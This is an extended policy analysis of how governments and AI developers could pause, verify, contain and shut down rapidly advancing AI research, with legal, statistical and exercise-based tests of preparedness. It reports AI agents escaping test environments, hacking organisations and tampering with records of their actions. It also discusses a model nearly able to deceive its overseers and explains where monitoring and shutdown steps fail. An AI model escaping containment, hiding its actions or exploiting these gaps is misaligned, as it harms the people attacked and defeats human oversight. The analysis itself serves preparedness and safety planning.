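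OpenAI's record of pretraining loss supports the complaint about definitions better than the post's own example does. Pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February. If OpenAI measured a generation by that loss, it might already have met the "Critical" condition when it rated Astra "High". There are good reasons not to use loss alone, and the framework also requires that the model itself cause the improvement, but specialists dispute whether it did in this case. OpenAI has not published a rule for choosing between the measures. The contents page of its system card for GPT-6.2 lists tests for "Critical" biological and cyber capabilities, but for self-improvement it lists only tests for "High" and some "additional informational assessments".

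The post's remaining complaints are about OpenAI's discretion. In the system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category without outside evaluators. OpenAI can also weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must say so publicly, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the competitor.

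The best reply to the charge that "Critical" comes too late is that OpenAI also plans to act earlier. It describes "High" as an earlier milestone, by which it should have made significant progress on the safety and security work that "Critical" will require. It also promises to add safeguards for any model it forecasts will reach "Critical", and to start work on safeguards before it makes a formal decision.

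OpenAI's handling of cyber risk supports this reply, because the company acted while it was still unsure. Soon after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" in its next model, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all its tool use, tested its behaviour before allowing internal use, and paused workloads that did not comply with the new rules.

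OpenAI then decided that Astra had reached "Critical" for cyber capabilities, and released it on 3 September. The 2025 framework requires the same halt at that level as it does for self-improvement, but only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so the release is consistent with the wording. Still, it suggests that in practice "Critical" means a partial pause and stronger controls, followed by release.

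Earlier thresholds can be poor guides to danger. A commenter on *Smokey, this is not 'Nam*, another LessWrong post, argues that acing benchmarks is very far from posing enough danger to justify a red line, and that AI's uneven abilities make clear lines hard to draw. The May post's proposal has this weakness. It would halt development when models succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two months, because a good researcher needs about that long to write a paper for a leading conference. The number is clear, but testers would need many two-month tasks to measure it. Models might also pass while lacking research judgement, or be dangerous before they passed.

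The objection is right about what OpenAI is required to do, though OpenAI has done better than required. Nothing in the framework forces the company to slow down between "High" and "Critical", when slowing down would be most useful. OpenAI could fix this by requiring further actions at intermediate speeds of progress, such as outside confirmation of the pace at twice the 2024 rate and limits on unsupervised research at three times.

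### Who could lawfully order a pause

If a company did not stop voluntarily, a government would have to find a legal power to force it to stop. Few of the available powers were designed for AI.

| | Who could act | On what evidence | How quickly | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The President, under emergency economic powers | A declared emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad | Days | A domestic training run is not obviously a foreign threat |
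| United States | A judge, if somebody with a valid claim asks | Usually, likely harm that money could not repair | Days for a temporary order, months or years for a final one | The evidence is inside the companies |
| United Kingdom | A senior minister, under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Serious damage to welfare, the environment or security is happening or about to happen, and the need is urgent | Hours or days | Applies only within the United Kingdom |
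| European Union | The European Commission, under the AI Act | For orders to reduce a risk, a "serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation | No fixed deadline; probably weeks or months | Research on a model before it goes on the market is exempt |

The United States matters most, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which owns Google DeepMind, are American companies. It also has the least suitable powers. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President block transactions in response to threats from abroad. He might argue that foreign spies or foreign chips make a domestic AI system such a threat, but the company could challenge him in court. The Commerce Department can restrict chip exports, which affects where companies can train models but does not stop a training run inside the United States. State laws in California, New York and Illinois mainly require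 developers to report and publish information.

Nonprofits sued in California in November, asking a judge to bar more capable systems and to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into them. According to EconoTimes, the complaint names seven legal entities across five groups of developers. The case will be hard to prove because the nonprofits must rely largely on what the companies have chosen to publish.

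A bill that Anthropic drafted would give the federal government a clearer but narrow power to block AI models. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could use this power only by showing a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a different part, which would have overridden some state laws.

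Involving a court makes sense because it could stop a government from using a pause to favour one company over its rivals. Judges can issue emergency orders quickly, so the hearing need not take long. The difficulty is the word "imminent", which a judge might reasonably refuse to apply to a danger that is a year away at today's pace of research. At ten times that pace, the same danger is about five weeks away, and the government would still have to collect evidence, prepare its case and enforce the order. A better clause would let a court consider how fast progress is accelerating, and allow a short pause while the government gathers evidence for a longer one.

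Britain's new AI Cabinet Committee can speed up a decision but cannot supply the legal power for it. Ministers are expected to follow a cabinet committee's decisions, but the law gives powers to particular ministers. The Prime Minister's Office announced that Burnham would chair the committee and that its job would be "to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". The announcement mentioned no power to order a pause. A chairman who can settle an argument between departments in one meeting is still an advantage, provided the members already know which minister would sign the order and under which law.

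Ministers would most likely use the Civil Contingencies Act, which lets them ban specified activities in an emergency. Regulations made under it lapse seven days after they reach Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers did not use these powers even for COVID-19, so officials have little experience of them. An order could bind Google DeepMind's staff in London but might not cover the computers they use abroad. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring data centres under stricter rules. As introduced in 2025, it would also let the technology secretary give regulated firms directions to protect national security. Its drafters had attacks on data centres in mind, so a court might not let her use it against a customer's training run.

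The European Commission has the only power in the table that legislators wrote for general-purpose AI. Since August 2026 it has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is far more than New York's fine for a first violation. But the power concerns the European market, so the Commission would have little to withdraw if a developer kept its newest model in California and used it only to build the next one.

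### False alarms and missed alarms

Someone with the authority to act still has to decide how much evidence is enough. If they act on too little, they will halt useful research needlessly, and if they wait for certainty, they will sometimes act too late.

Suppose that over many years officials receive 100 ambiguous warnings, of which 10 are real. Under a cautious rule they order a pause after 27 warnings, 9 of them real. Under a strict rule they order one after only 8, of which 6 are real. The better rule depends on what each mistake costs:

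| | Cautious rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 18 | 2 |
| Missed alarms | 1 | 4 |
| Total cost if a false alarm costs £5 billion and a missed one £100 billion | £190 billion | £410 billion |
| Total cost if a false alarm costs £30 billion and a missed one £100 billion | £640 billion | £460 billion |

At £5 billion the cautious rule is much cheaper, even though two-thirds of its pauses are unnecessary, so frequent false alarms do not prove that a trigger is badly set. At £30 billion the strict rule is better.

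The same reasoning gives a threshold for a single warning. Officials should act if:

probability that the danger is real > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed alarm)

That is about 5% if a false alarm costs £5 billion, and 23% if it costs £30 billion. The cost of a missed alarm here is the loss that acting would have prevented, so a pause that probably won't work needs stronger evidence.

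Cheap actions need much less evidence. Suppose pausing one training job for two days costs £50 million and would prevent only a tenth of the £100 billion loss. Officials should order the pause if the chance of danger is above 0.5%. It therefore makes sense to set several triggers for the same danger, so that brief, reversible steps come early and expensive ones follow only as the evidence grows. OpenAI took an early step of this kind when it paused non-compliant workloads while still unsure about Astra.

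The formula also shows why a company is the wrong judge of its own threshold. If it would bear the whole £5 billion cost of a false alarm but only £10 billion of the £100 billion cost of a missed alarm, its own interests would lead it to wait until the probability reached 33%, while the public would want it to act at 5%. Its executives may care about the public as well as profits, but the company still has an incentive to act later than the public would want.

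A court could also set the bar too high by interpreting Anthropic's clause to mean that a catastrophe must be more likely than not. That would make the threshold 50%, which is right only if a false alarm does as much harm as a missed catastrophe. The phrase "catastrophic risk" might also cover a 10% chance of catastrophe. Congress could remove the doubt by specifying how probable the harm has to be.

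These harms are hard to estimate, and some build up over time. After several pauses in which nothing happened, companies may resist the next order and ministers may hesitate to give it. But a pause that prevented a disaster can look the same as an unnecessary one. Officials should therefore write down what they expect to find if the danger is real before they order a pause, and investigate during it.

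### Testing whether anyone can decide

An evaluator can learn a good deal by asking the people involved, separately, who decides. She might give eight people the same one-page scenario: officials in the Prime Minister's office, the technology department and the AI Security Institute, government lawyers, and managers at a developer. In it, the developer's agents have begun to alter the training code of their successor without permission. Each person answers alone and without looking anything up:

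- Who may order the developer to stop, and under which law?
- What evidence does that person need?
- By when must they decide?
- Who decides if they cannot be reached?

Suppose five of the eight officials name the technology secretary, two name the Prime Minister and one names the AI Cabinet Committee. A majority agrees, but only 11 of the 28 possible pairs (39%) give the same answer. The evaluator should measure agreement between pairs because in an emergency the official who calls for a decision and the one who receives the call both have to know whose job it is. She should then have a lawyer check the answers, since all eight could agree on a minister who lacks the legal power to decide. The evaluator could ask a developer's staff the same questions about who may stop a training run at night.

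A harder test is to time a decision on an ambiguous signal. The evaluator could give ministers a case in which loss is falling seven times as fast as before, the usual tests show nothing unusual, and the developer attributes the faster fall to a change in its data. Timing would start when the first official received the evidence. It would end only when the person with legal authority had either signed an order that a lawyer considered valid or recorded a decision not to act, with reasons and a date for reviewing it.

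Before each decision, the participants should write down how likely they think the danger is and how harmful a false alarm would be. This would show whether a minister who didn't act thought the danger was unlikely, or thought it was likely but was unwilling to give the order. More evidence would help in the first case, and a stricter duty to act would help in the second.

As in the tests of auditors, some cases should turn out to be harmless. The evaluator should decide beforehand which cases are dangerous, and should record false alarms, missed alarms and time taken together, because a minister who always decides within an hour but misses half of the real dangers is not well prepared, nor is one who is always right but a week too late to act.

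## Slowing, containing and absorbing rapid progress

After a minister signs a valid order to stop a developer's research, someone must stop the computers, ideally without cutting off hospitals and banks that use the same data centre. If that fails, someone must contain the AI systems involved and deal with the harm they cause. A government can prepare for some of this in weeks, but other parts take years.

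### Pausing a research job

A data centre may run a developer's training jobs, its research agents and its service to paying customers on the same kind of chips. Chan and colleagues want governments to work out with developers and data-centre operators how to pause only the research. An operator can switch off chips but often can't see what a customer is using them for, so the developer has to label its jobs beforehand. Both companies need written conditions for restarting and someone available at any hour who can tell whether an order to pause is genuine.

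Pausing a training run requires no new technology, because developers save copies of a model during training and can resume later without losing much work. OpenAI paused some of its jobs when it was unsure how dangerous GPT-6 Astra was. Willing companies could probably agree on labels, contacts and restart rules within a few months.

Forcing unwilling companies to act takes longer. In July 2026 a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). But in mid-September, *AI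 regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that no vote on AI regulation was likely soon.

An evaluator could test whether a pause works by ordering one on a harmless job without warning. The evaluator would time how long the chips took to fall idle, confirm from their power use that they had, and check whether the same work had started elsewhere. The pause has failed if, for example, agents restart the job in another data centre an hour later.

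### Limiting how fast capabilities grow

Chan and colleagues also suggest limiting how much capabilities can rise in a given period. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, better software alone now adds roughly one point a month, because each doubling of efficiency takes about 4.5 months and adds about 4.5 points. Suppose a law allowed a developer to gain six points in any three months. That would leave room for today's software progress and some growth in computing power. If software progress were ten times faster, it would use up the allowance in 18 days, and the developer would then have to wait about ten weeks before making further gains.

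The gain is hard to measure. A developer close to its limit would have a reason to test its newest model badly or late. Public test scores also failed to show the change in OpenAI's pretraining loss. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, but it would not stop better software from speeding up research. Officials would need several months of results from inside the companies just to set a sensible limit. They could trust that limit only if outside testers got the same scores as the developers using the same internal models.

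*The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission* (Cilluffo and Sellers, 2026) proposes checkpoints at which a developer would have to present a credible case that its safeguards were adequate before taking a high-risk step. Uncertainty would not automatically count as permission. The advantage of checkpoints is that they depend on how good the safeguards are, whereas a speed limit slows safe and dangerous systems alike. But a government needs experts who can tell a good safety case from a bad one.

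### Checking that rivals have paused too

A country may refuse to pause unless it can check that its rivals have paused as well. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in two. Inspectors have to confirm that a country's declared computing jobs are what it claims, and that it has no undeclared ones, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification:

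| Layer | How it works | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they do, for confidential analysis | Some features are common, but technical problems remain and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides copy the data passing between chips | Needs research; some versions would fit existing chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare power use with declared jobs and rerun some of the work | Needs research, and separate computers that both sides trust |
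| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon |
| Intelligence agencies | Spies and intercepted messages reveal violations | Already exist, but outsiders can't easily check their findings |

Several layers are better than one because a cheat has to evade them all. If they are independent:

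chance of detection = 1 − (chance that layer 1 misses it × chance that layer 2 misses it × …)

Suppose each of the three layers that depend on people has a 50% chance of revealing a secret training run. If they fail independently, their combined chance of revealing it is 88%. But a state that frightened its engineers into silence could weaken all three at once, and in the worst case the combined chance would fall to 50%, the same as for one layer. Adding a hardware layer that also has a 50% chance, but fails independently of the others, would raise it to 75%. The case for funding hardware research therefore rests largely on the hardware layer failing for different reasons than the existing layers.

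New chips will probably take longest because better hardware typically requires years of manufacturing and construction, as Chan and colleagues note. Baker and colleagues recommend piloting the proposed methods and trying to defeat them before states rely on them. For example, one team could try to hide a training run in a test data centre while another tries to find it.

Their proposals also cover only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, which limits their use in a short pause. If progress were ten times as fast as it is today, a country that cheated undetected for one month would gain what now takes ten months.

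### Containing systems inside the developer

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had left test environments and hacked real organisations. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that many of the companies' researchers think there may have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes. That is a guess, but they can't rule it out, which shows how poor the monitoring was.

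In October three American agencies responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices. ("Super intelligence" is now the American government's preferred term for AI.) The agencies are NIST, which sets technical standards; the NSA, an intelligence agency; and CISA, which protects civilian networks. They advise developers to give agents only the access they need, keep network connections to a minimum, and assume that agents will often find weaknesses. They also recommend running drills, scoring the severity of incidents, and recording near misses as well as incidents.

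The agencies warn against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. But Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that companies had come close to doing this because agents produce too much data for people to read. Suppose agents produce a million transcripts a day and staff read 1,000 at random. If one transcript in 1,000 shows a particular misbehaviour, staff have a 63% chance of seeing at least one example. If a single agent breaks out once, their chance of reading that transcript is 0.1%. Staff can therefore find recurring misbehaviour by sampling, but they need automatic alarms to catch a rare escape.

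Johnson adds that the agencies want executives, once informed of the risks, to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. That makes sense for restarts, but waiting for an executive could waste valuable minutes when a pause is urgent, so the engineer on duty should be able to stop a job first and explain the decision afterwards.

A developer can build an isolated environment with existing technology, probably in weeks or months, but isolation makes research less convenient, so staff will be tempted to loosen it. The best evidence that it works would be skilled outsiders failing to find a way out, and a planted alarm quickly reaching someone who stops the job.

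### Stopping a system that has got out

Containment becomes much harder once a system runs on computers that its developer does not control. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, set out six increasingly drastic steps that American companies or officials might take:

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | The developer, or the firm using the system | Nobody is watching closely enough, or the system hides its activity |
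| Cut off the system's accounts and network access | The developer or cloud provider | Nobody has a full list of its accounts |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running elsewhere |
| Shut down the data centre | Its operator | The operator refuses or can't be reached, and a court order takes time |
| Force network companies to disconnect it | Several private firms | They miss a connection, or the legal power is unclear |
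| Cut the electricity | The power company or government | Backup power keeps the computers running |

They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly, and that the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts. Even a lawful order might achieve little, since data centres in two recent events lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so an escaped system could operate in many more places.

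The study covers American powers and a system that officials can locate. If a system could copy itself to new computers faster than officials could issue orders, cutting the power would probably fail. But when an AI system is doing research inside a frontier developer, the developer controls the first three steps. The developer has a far better chance of stopping the system before it leaves its computers than any government has afterwards.

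*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, for accidents such as many agents interacting faster than people can supervise them. For a system that deliberately works against people, it recommends planned escalation, from closer monitoring to cutting off networks and, at the extreme, power. In either case, responders have to remove the threat before they lift the restrictions, or the incident will resume.

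He argues that companies could install circuit breakers now with little political difficulty, while escalation needs national security-level authority. During an emergency, though, officials may struggle to tell which response is needed. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face coordinated without instructions, which resembles an accident, but they also tried to tamper with the records of their actions, which resembles deliberate resistance. Officials should therefore choose early steps that make sense for both an accident and deliberate resistance.

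### Can safety research keep up?

Containment gains time for researchers to fix what went wrong, but they also need to keep up with new models. Suppose a developer starts using a new model every three months, while its safety team needs four months to test the safeguards for each one before starting on the next:

| Model | Staff start using it | Safeguards pass their tests | Time in use without tested safeguards |
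|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 0 | Month 4 | 4 months |
| Second | Month 3 | Month 8 | 5 months |
| Third | Month 6 | Month 12 | 6 months |
| Fourth | Month 9 | Month 16 | 7 months |

The delay grows by a month with every model, although the safety team never slows down. The last column is also a simple measure of whether safety research is keeping pace. If its numbers are growing, the developer needs to put more people and computing power into safety or release models to its staff less often.

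AI systems may also speed up safety research, though this helps only if people can check the results. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts did. They suggest that governments could support safety work with tax incentives, prizes and computing power. But they also report that recent models have become harder to oversee, and that nobody has worked out how to use AI reliably for oversight.

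### What the United States has built since 2024

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the US government could detect and respond to three emergencies: a system escaping control, foreign theft of a powerful model, and misuse of a public model to make biological weapons. It noted that the National Preparedness Report did not include AI risks.

In their first scenario, which is about automated AI research, a company's older model has sped up its research two- to threefold, and a new one speeds it up tenfold. Tests suggest that the new model is nearly able to deceive the scientists overseeing it, but the company uses it anyway because it fears a less cautious competitor. Some employees are worried and don't know whom in government to tell. The scenario was speculative, but METR's estimate of the pace of research at Anthropic two years later is close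 to the scenario's starting point.

The table compares eight of the ten recommendations by Wasil and colleagues with what had happened by late 2026. It leaves out an expert hotline and regular government interviews with developers' staff, because progress on those is harder to trace.

| Proposal in 2024 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government inspectors inside AI companies | Independent assessors work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, by the companies' invitation |
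| An AI emergency preparedness unit | President Trump has called for an AI "czar" and an "AI Force"; in September Cilluffo and Sellers found the details unclear |
| More government expertise | NIST and the NSA have centres for advanced AI |
| Plans and triggers for particular emergencies | Federal agencies have published voluntary practices for developers |
| Regular drills | The same practices include drills by developers |
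| Protection against theft of models | Developers promise stronger security as capabilities rise |
| Clear responsibilities for each agency | A bill would let Homeland Security order shutdowns |
| International coordination | Britain is seeking a "Manchester Compact" |

Most of this progress is voluntary, and much of it happened at companies. The government's capacities have grown slowly. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to help bring AI into the work and technical equipment of emergency response teams. Ten months later, Raunak and Cihon (2026) were still comparing definitions of an AI incident in their slides. The voluntary practices followed in October 2026, 15 months after the plan.

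Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the Trump administration to set federal standards and test models more rigorously (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

RAND, an American research organisation, has done much of the work on what to do after losing control of an AI system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for when such an incident should start an emergency response. It recommends shared definitions, protection for whistleblowers, and regular practice in passing warnings upwards. It cautions that containment may fail if a system gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices.

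Later RAND work suggests that the threshold is even harder to set. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux argues that people could gradually hand over decisions without any dramatic moment of loss. An emergency plan triggered by such a moment might never start. The evidence on what would work is also thin. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar asked 24 experts for their judgement because the effectiveness of the available measures was so uncertain.

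### Plans for the harm that gets through

Rapid progress could cause several kinds of emergency, and a plan for one may be little use in another:

| Emergency | What must exist beforehand | Slowest part to build | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Offline backups, manual procedures and repair teams | Replacing old computer systems: years | Benefits still arrive on time during an unannounced outage |
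| Biological attack | Disease surveillance, medical stocks and vaccine factories | Factories: years | Manufacturers deliver test doses by a deadline |
| Sudden job losses | A benefits office that can enrol people quickly | New laws, staff and software: months or years | The office pays a surge of test claims on time |
| Loss of control | Agreed triggers, contacts at data centres, and backups for services that a shutdown would interrupt | Food and power supplies that can withstand a long shutdown: years | Several companies stop a harmless test system together |

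These times are approximate, but Chan and colleagues likewise warn that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years. Planning for cyberattacks is furthest along. Matthews reports in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* that the United States published a national response plan in 2016 and drafted an update in December 2024. The draft grades incidents on six levels, the lowest being insignificant and the highest an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or lives.

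CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (1 December 2026) reports numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents against federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure. The agents let attackers work faster and hit more targets, but the methods are familiar, so existing defences still help. Existing plans may therefore contain the right measures but allow too much time to carry them out.

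When absorbing job losses, spare capacity matters more than total capacity. Suppose a benefits office receives 50,000 claims a week and can process 60,000. With spare capacity of 10,000 a week, it would take 50 weeks to clear an extra 500,000 claims. If the office could double its total capacity to 120,000 a week, it would clear them in about seven weeks.

China has a general emergency system that it could apply to AI. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a unified framework dating from the early 2000s defines who is responsible for what and makes preparation compulsory. The country's Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases, from prevention to reconstruction. In 2025, the Chinese standards committee TC260 added preventing loss of control to the principles of its AI safety framework. These measures give officials a process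 to follow, but they aren't evidence that officials could stop an AI system.

AI tools could help governments respond faster. RAND's *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo et al., 2026) counted 1,179 AI products for emergency work, but it lists as an open question whether large language models can support such work effectively. A government that depends on these tools also needs a way to work without them, in case the emergency is a fault in the AI system itself.

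Tools don't remove the need for people. An official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). A Federal News Network commentary, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), argues that the government must start rebuilding its expertise now. One official and one commentary don't establish how much expertise the government has lost, but they suggest that new AI centres could be growing while other departments lose the staff who would have to act on the centres' warnings.

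Governments could also keep a list of outside specialists to call in a crisis, but its length is a poor measure of how many could help. If 12 of the 30 people on a list work for the developer under investigation, another 8 have no security clearance and another 5 can't be reached at the weekend, only 5 are available. An unannounced call would show how many people could start work that day. Building a useful list could take months because of the clearances.

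### Coordination and public trust

The case for including coordination between agencies is strong because many of these responses pass from one organisation to another. In Colgan and colleagues' six steps, different organisations may notice the problem, control the model, run the data centre and supply the electricity. If the cyber agency disconnects a data centre without telling the health department, it could stop an attack but also shut down a hospital's appointment system. Evidence from real AI emergencies is scarce, so the case rests mainly on this reasoning.

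The case for including public trust in preparedness is weaker, because the COVID-19 studies could not show that trust reduced infections, and narrower, because trust matters more for protecting people from harm than for halting research. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* raises a good question for planners, which is who would speak to the public if false messages flooded their feeds, but the post offers an argument rather than evidence. An evaluator could test part of the answer by sending genuine and fake practice alerts to volunteers and counting how many can tell them apart.

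### Objections to powers to slow AI

A government could abuse a power to halt research. It might set the legal threshold so that it covers a critic's company but not a friend's, or use inspections to obtain trade secrets. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They propose limiting verification to very large computing projects, using technology that keeps data confidential, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

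Requiring several approvals can slow an emergency order. Suppose three officials must all sign, and each has a 90% chance of being available within an hour. The chance that all three are available within the hour is 73%. Requiring any two signatures instead raises the chance to 97% and still prevents any official from acting alone. The officials would have to be independent of one another, since two people who answer to the same minister provide little protection. Short time limits, published reasons and court review would also help.

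A pause could also delay medical cures, which Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring years or decades earlier. If a future treatment would save 120,000 lives a year, and a one-month pause delayed it by a month, 10,000 more people would die. This is a good reason to keep pauses brief and limit them to the dangerous research, so that doctors and scientists can keep using existing models. The power to pause is still worth having, because a disaster could kill far more people and delay the same treatment for longer.

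The hardest objection to answer is that restraint may let a rival take the lead. Cilluffo and Sellers support temporary pauses, but warn that America can't count on warnings or restraint from a Chinese developer that reaches a dangerous capability first. How much of its lead a developer loses by pausing depends on the rival's speed. Suppose the leader is four months ahead at today's pace of progress and stops for two weeks. A rival moving at today's pace would close only two weeks of the gap, but one moving ten times as fast would close all of it in about 12 days. The same pause could therefore lose far more of the lead late in an acceleration than early in it.

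Verification is the main reply, because it would let each side pause on condition that the other does, but its hardware layers are not ready. Until they are, an American order could at least bind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the same time, so that none lost ground to the others. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that resilience and risk management are part of competing successfully, since a country gains less from AI if damaging incidents keep interrupting its use.

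Whether to pause alone also depends on where the danger comes from. If a developer's own agents are escaping, pausing them removes that danger even if every rival carries on. But if any country's next generation of models could escape control, a pause by one country would give at most brief protection.

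## Testing capacities with exercises and real incidents

A government can agree with developers on how to pause research, and prepare its hospitals and benefits offices for harm that isn't prevented, without knowing whether these measures would work. It can find out by reading the plans, rehearsing them, or studying real incidents.

### Six kinds of test

The table lists six kinds of test, starting with the one that reveals least about how people would perform. The example throughout is an order to stop a dangerous training run.

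| Test | In the example | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | A lawyer reads the plan and the law | That no minister has the power to give the order | Whether anyone would follow the plan |
| Discussion exercise | Officials talk through a scenario around a table | Disagreements about who decides, and questions nobody had considered | How long each step takes |
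| Timed drill of one function | An official tries to reach the developer's duty engineer at night | The speed of that step | Whether the steps fit together |
| Full exercise | Ministers, lawyers, the developer and the data centre act out the whole response | Delays where work passes between organisations | How people perform without months of notice |
| Unannounced test | The same people must stop a harmless job without warning | Everyday readiness | How people act when mistakes cost lives or billions of pounds |
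| Real incident | They must stop a dangerous system | Performance under real pressure | How they would cope with something worse or different |

A pass means more further down the table, but a failure can be just as informative near the top. Suppose that half of all governments could stop a dangerous run. Of those, 95% pass a document review and 80% pass an unannounced test. Of the governments that could not stop one, 70% pass the review and 10% pass the test. Since the two groups are the same size:

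chance that a government is able, given a pass = share of able governments that pass ÷ (share of able governments that pass + share of unable governments that pass)

Passing the document review raises the chance from 50% to 58%, while passing the unannounced test raises it to 89%. Failing has a similar effect in both cases, lowering the chance to 14% for the review and 18% for the test. It therefore makes sense to start with cheap tests such as the review, since there is little point in rehearsing an order if the review would show that no minister can lawfully give it.

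Even a real incident can mislead people about how prepared they are if it is mild. An official review called Britain's response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic "proportionate and effective", but warned that a more severe pandemic would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, concludes that the experience gave British governments a false sense of security.

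### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, more than 950 people spent three days rehearsing Britain's response to a severe flu pandemic. They came from 13 government departments, the devolved administrations, the health services, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, which bring together local emergency and public services. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) describes a "command post exercise", in which participants worked where they would in a real pandemic, emailed and telephoned one another, and held four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. The scenario began in the pandemic's seventh week, with a vaccine on order but not yet available. The virus was expected to infect up to half the population and kill 200,000 to 400,000 people.

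Public Health England found that the command structures were sound but that Britain's plans, policies and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Some plans referred to organisations that no longer existed. Some organisations had no written plans and relied on what staff remembered from 2009. The NHS intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that social care could look after them.

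The exercise probably made Britain look better prepared than it was. Planners had contacted participants nine months earlier, and most of the eight local forums had revised and rehearsed their plans in the meantime. The forums also relied on a few specialists, for example in managing large numbers of deaths. In a real pandemic, the same specialists might have had to advise all 42 forums, five times as many.

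The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons. A committee of ministers, which met for the last time in February 2017, had a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board set up that March to act on them. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018, while officials worked on preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. It completed a draft emergency bill and some of the work on managing deaths, but work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete in June 2020, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry.

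The UK government's *About Exercise Cygnus* states, by contrast, that "actions on all 22 recommendations have been taken forward". Both statements can be true, because officials can take an action forward for years without finishing it. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry he had been reassured that a board with resources was dealing with the problems.

A smaller exercise in February 2016, Exercise Alice, came closer to the real pandemic by rehearsing an outbreak of the coronavirus disease MERS. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its own MERS outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They proposed 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The Department of Health didn't assign anyone to the actions, and it completed neither of these two.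 Meanwhile, South Korea built a network of laboratories that could expand testing rapidly, and it was detecting COVID-19 cases in January 2020.

The inquiry concludes that exercises and their reports "became an end in themselves", and that Britain would have been far better prepared if it had implemented their lessons. It blames this failure on bureaucracy, competing demands on staff and the loss of institutional memory, and says secrecy may have contributed. The Local Government Association saw the Cygnus report only after another organisation went to court in 2020.

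The inquiry also criticises the exercises because none of them rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Cygnus started in week seven of its simulated pandemic, so participants could not practise stopping the virus early.

### Crimson Contagion

The United States held its own flu exercise from 13 to 16 August 2019. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran it with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private organisations. In the scenario, tourists carried a new flu virus out of China, and doctors found the first American case in Chicago. The exercise began 47 days after that case, with forecasts of 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States.

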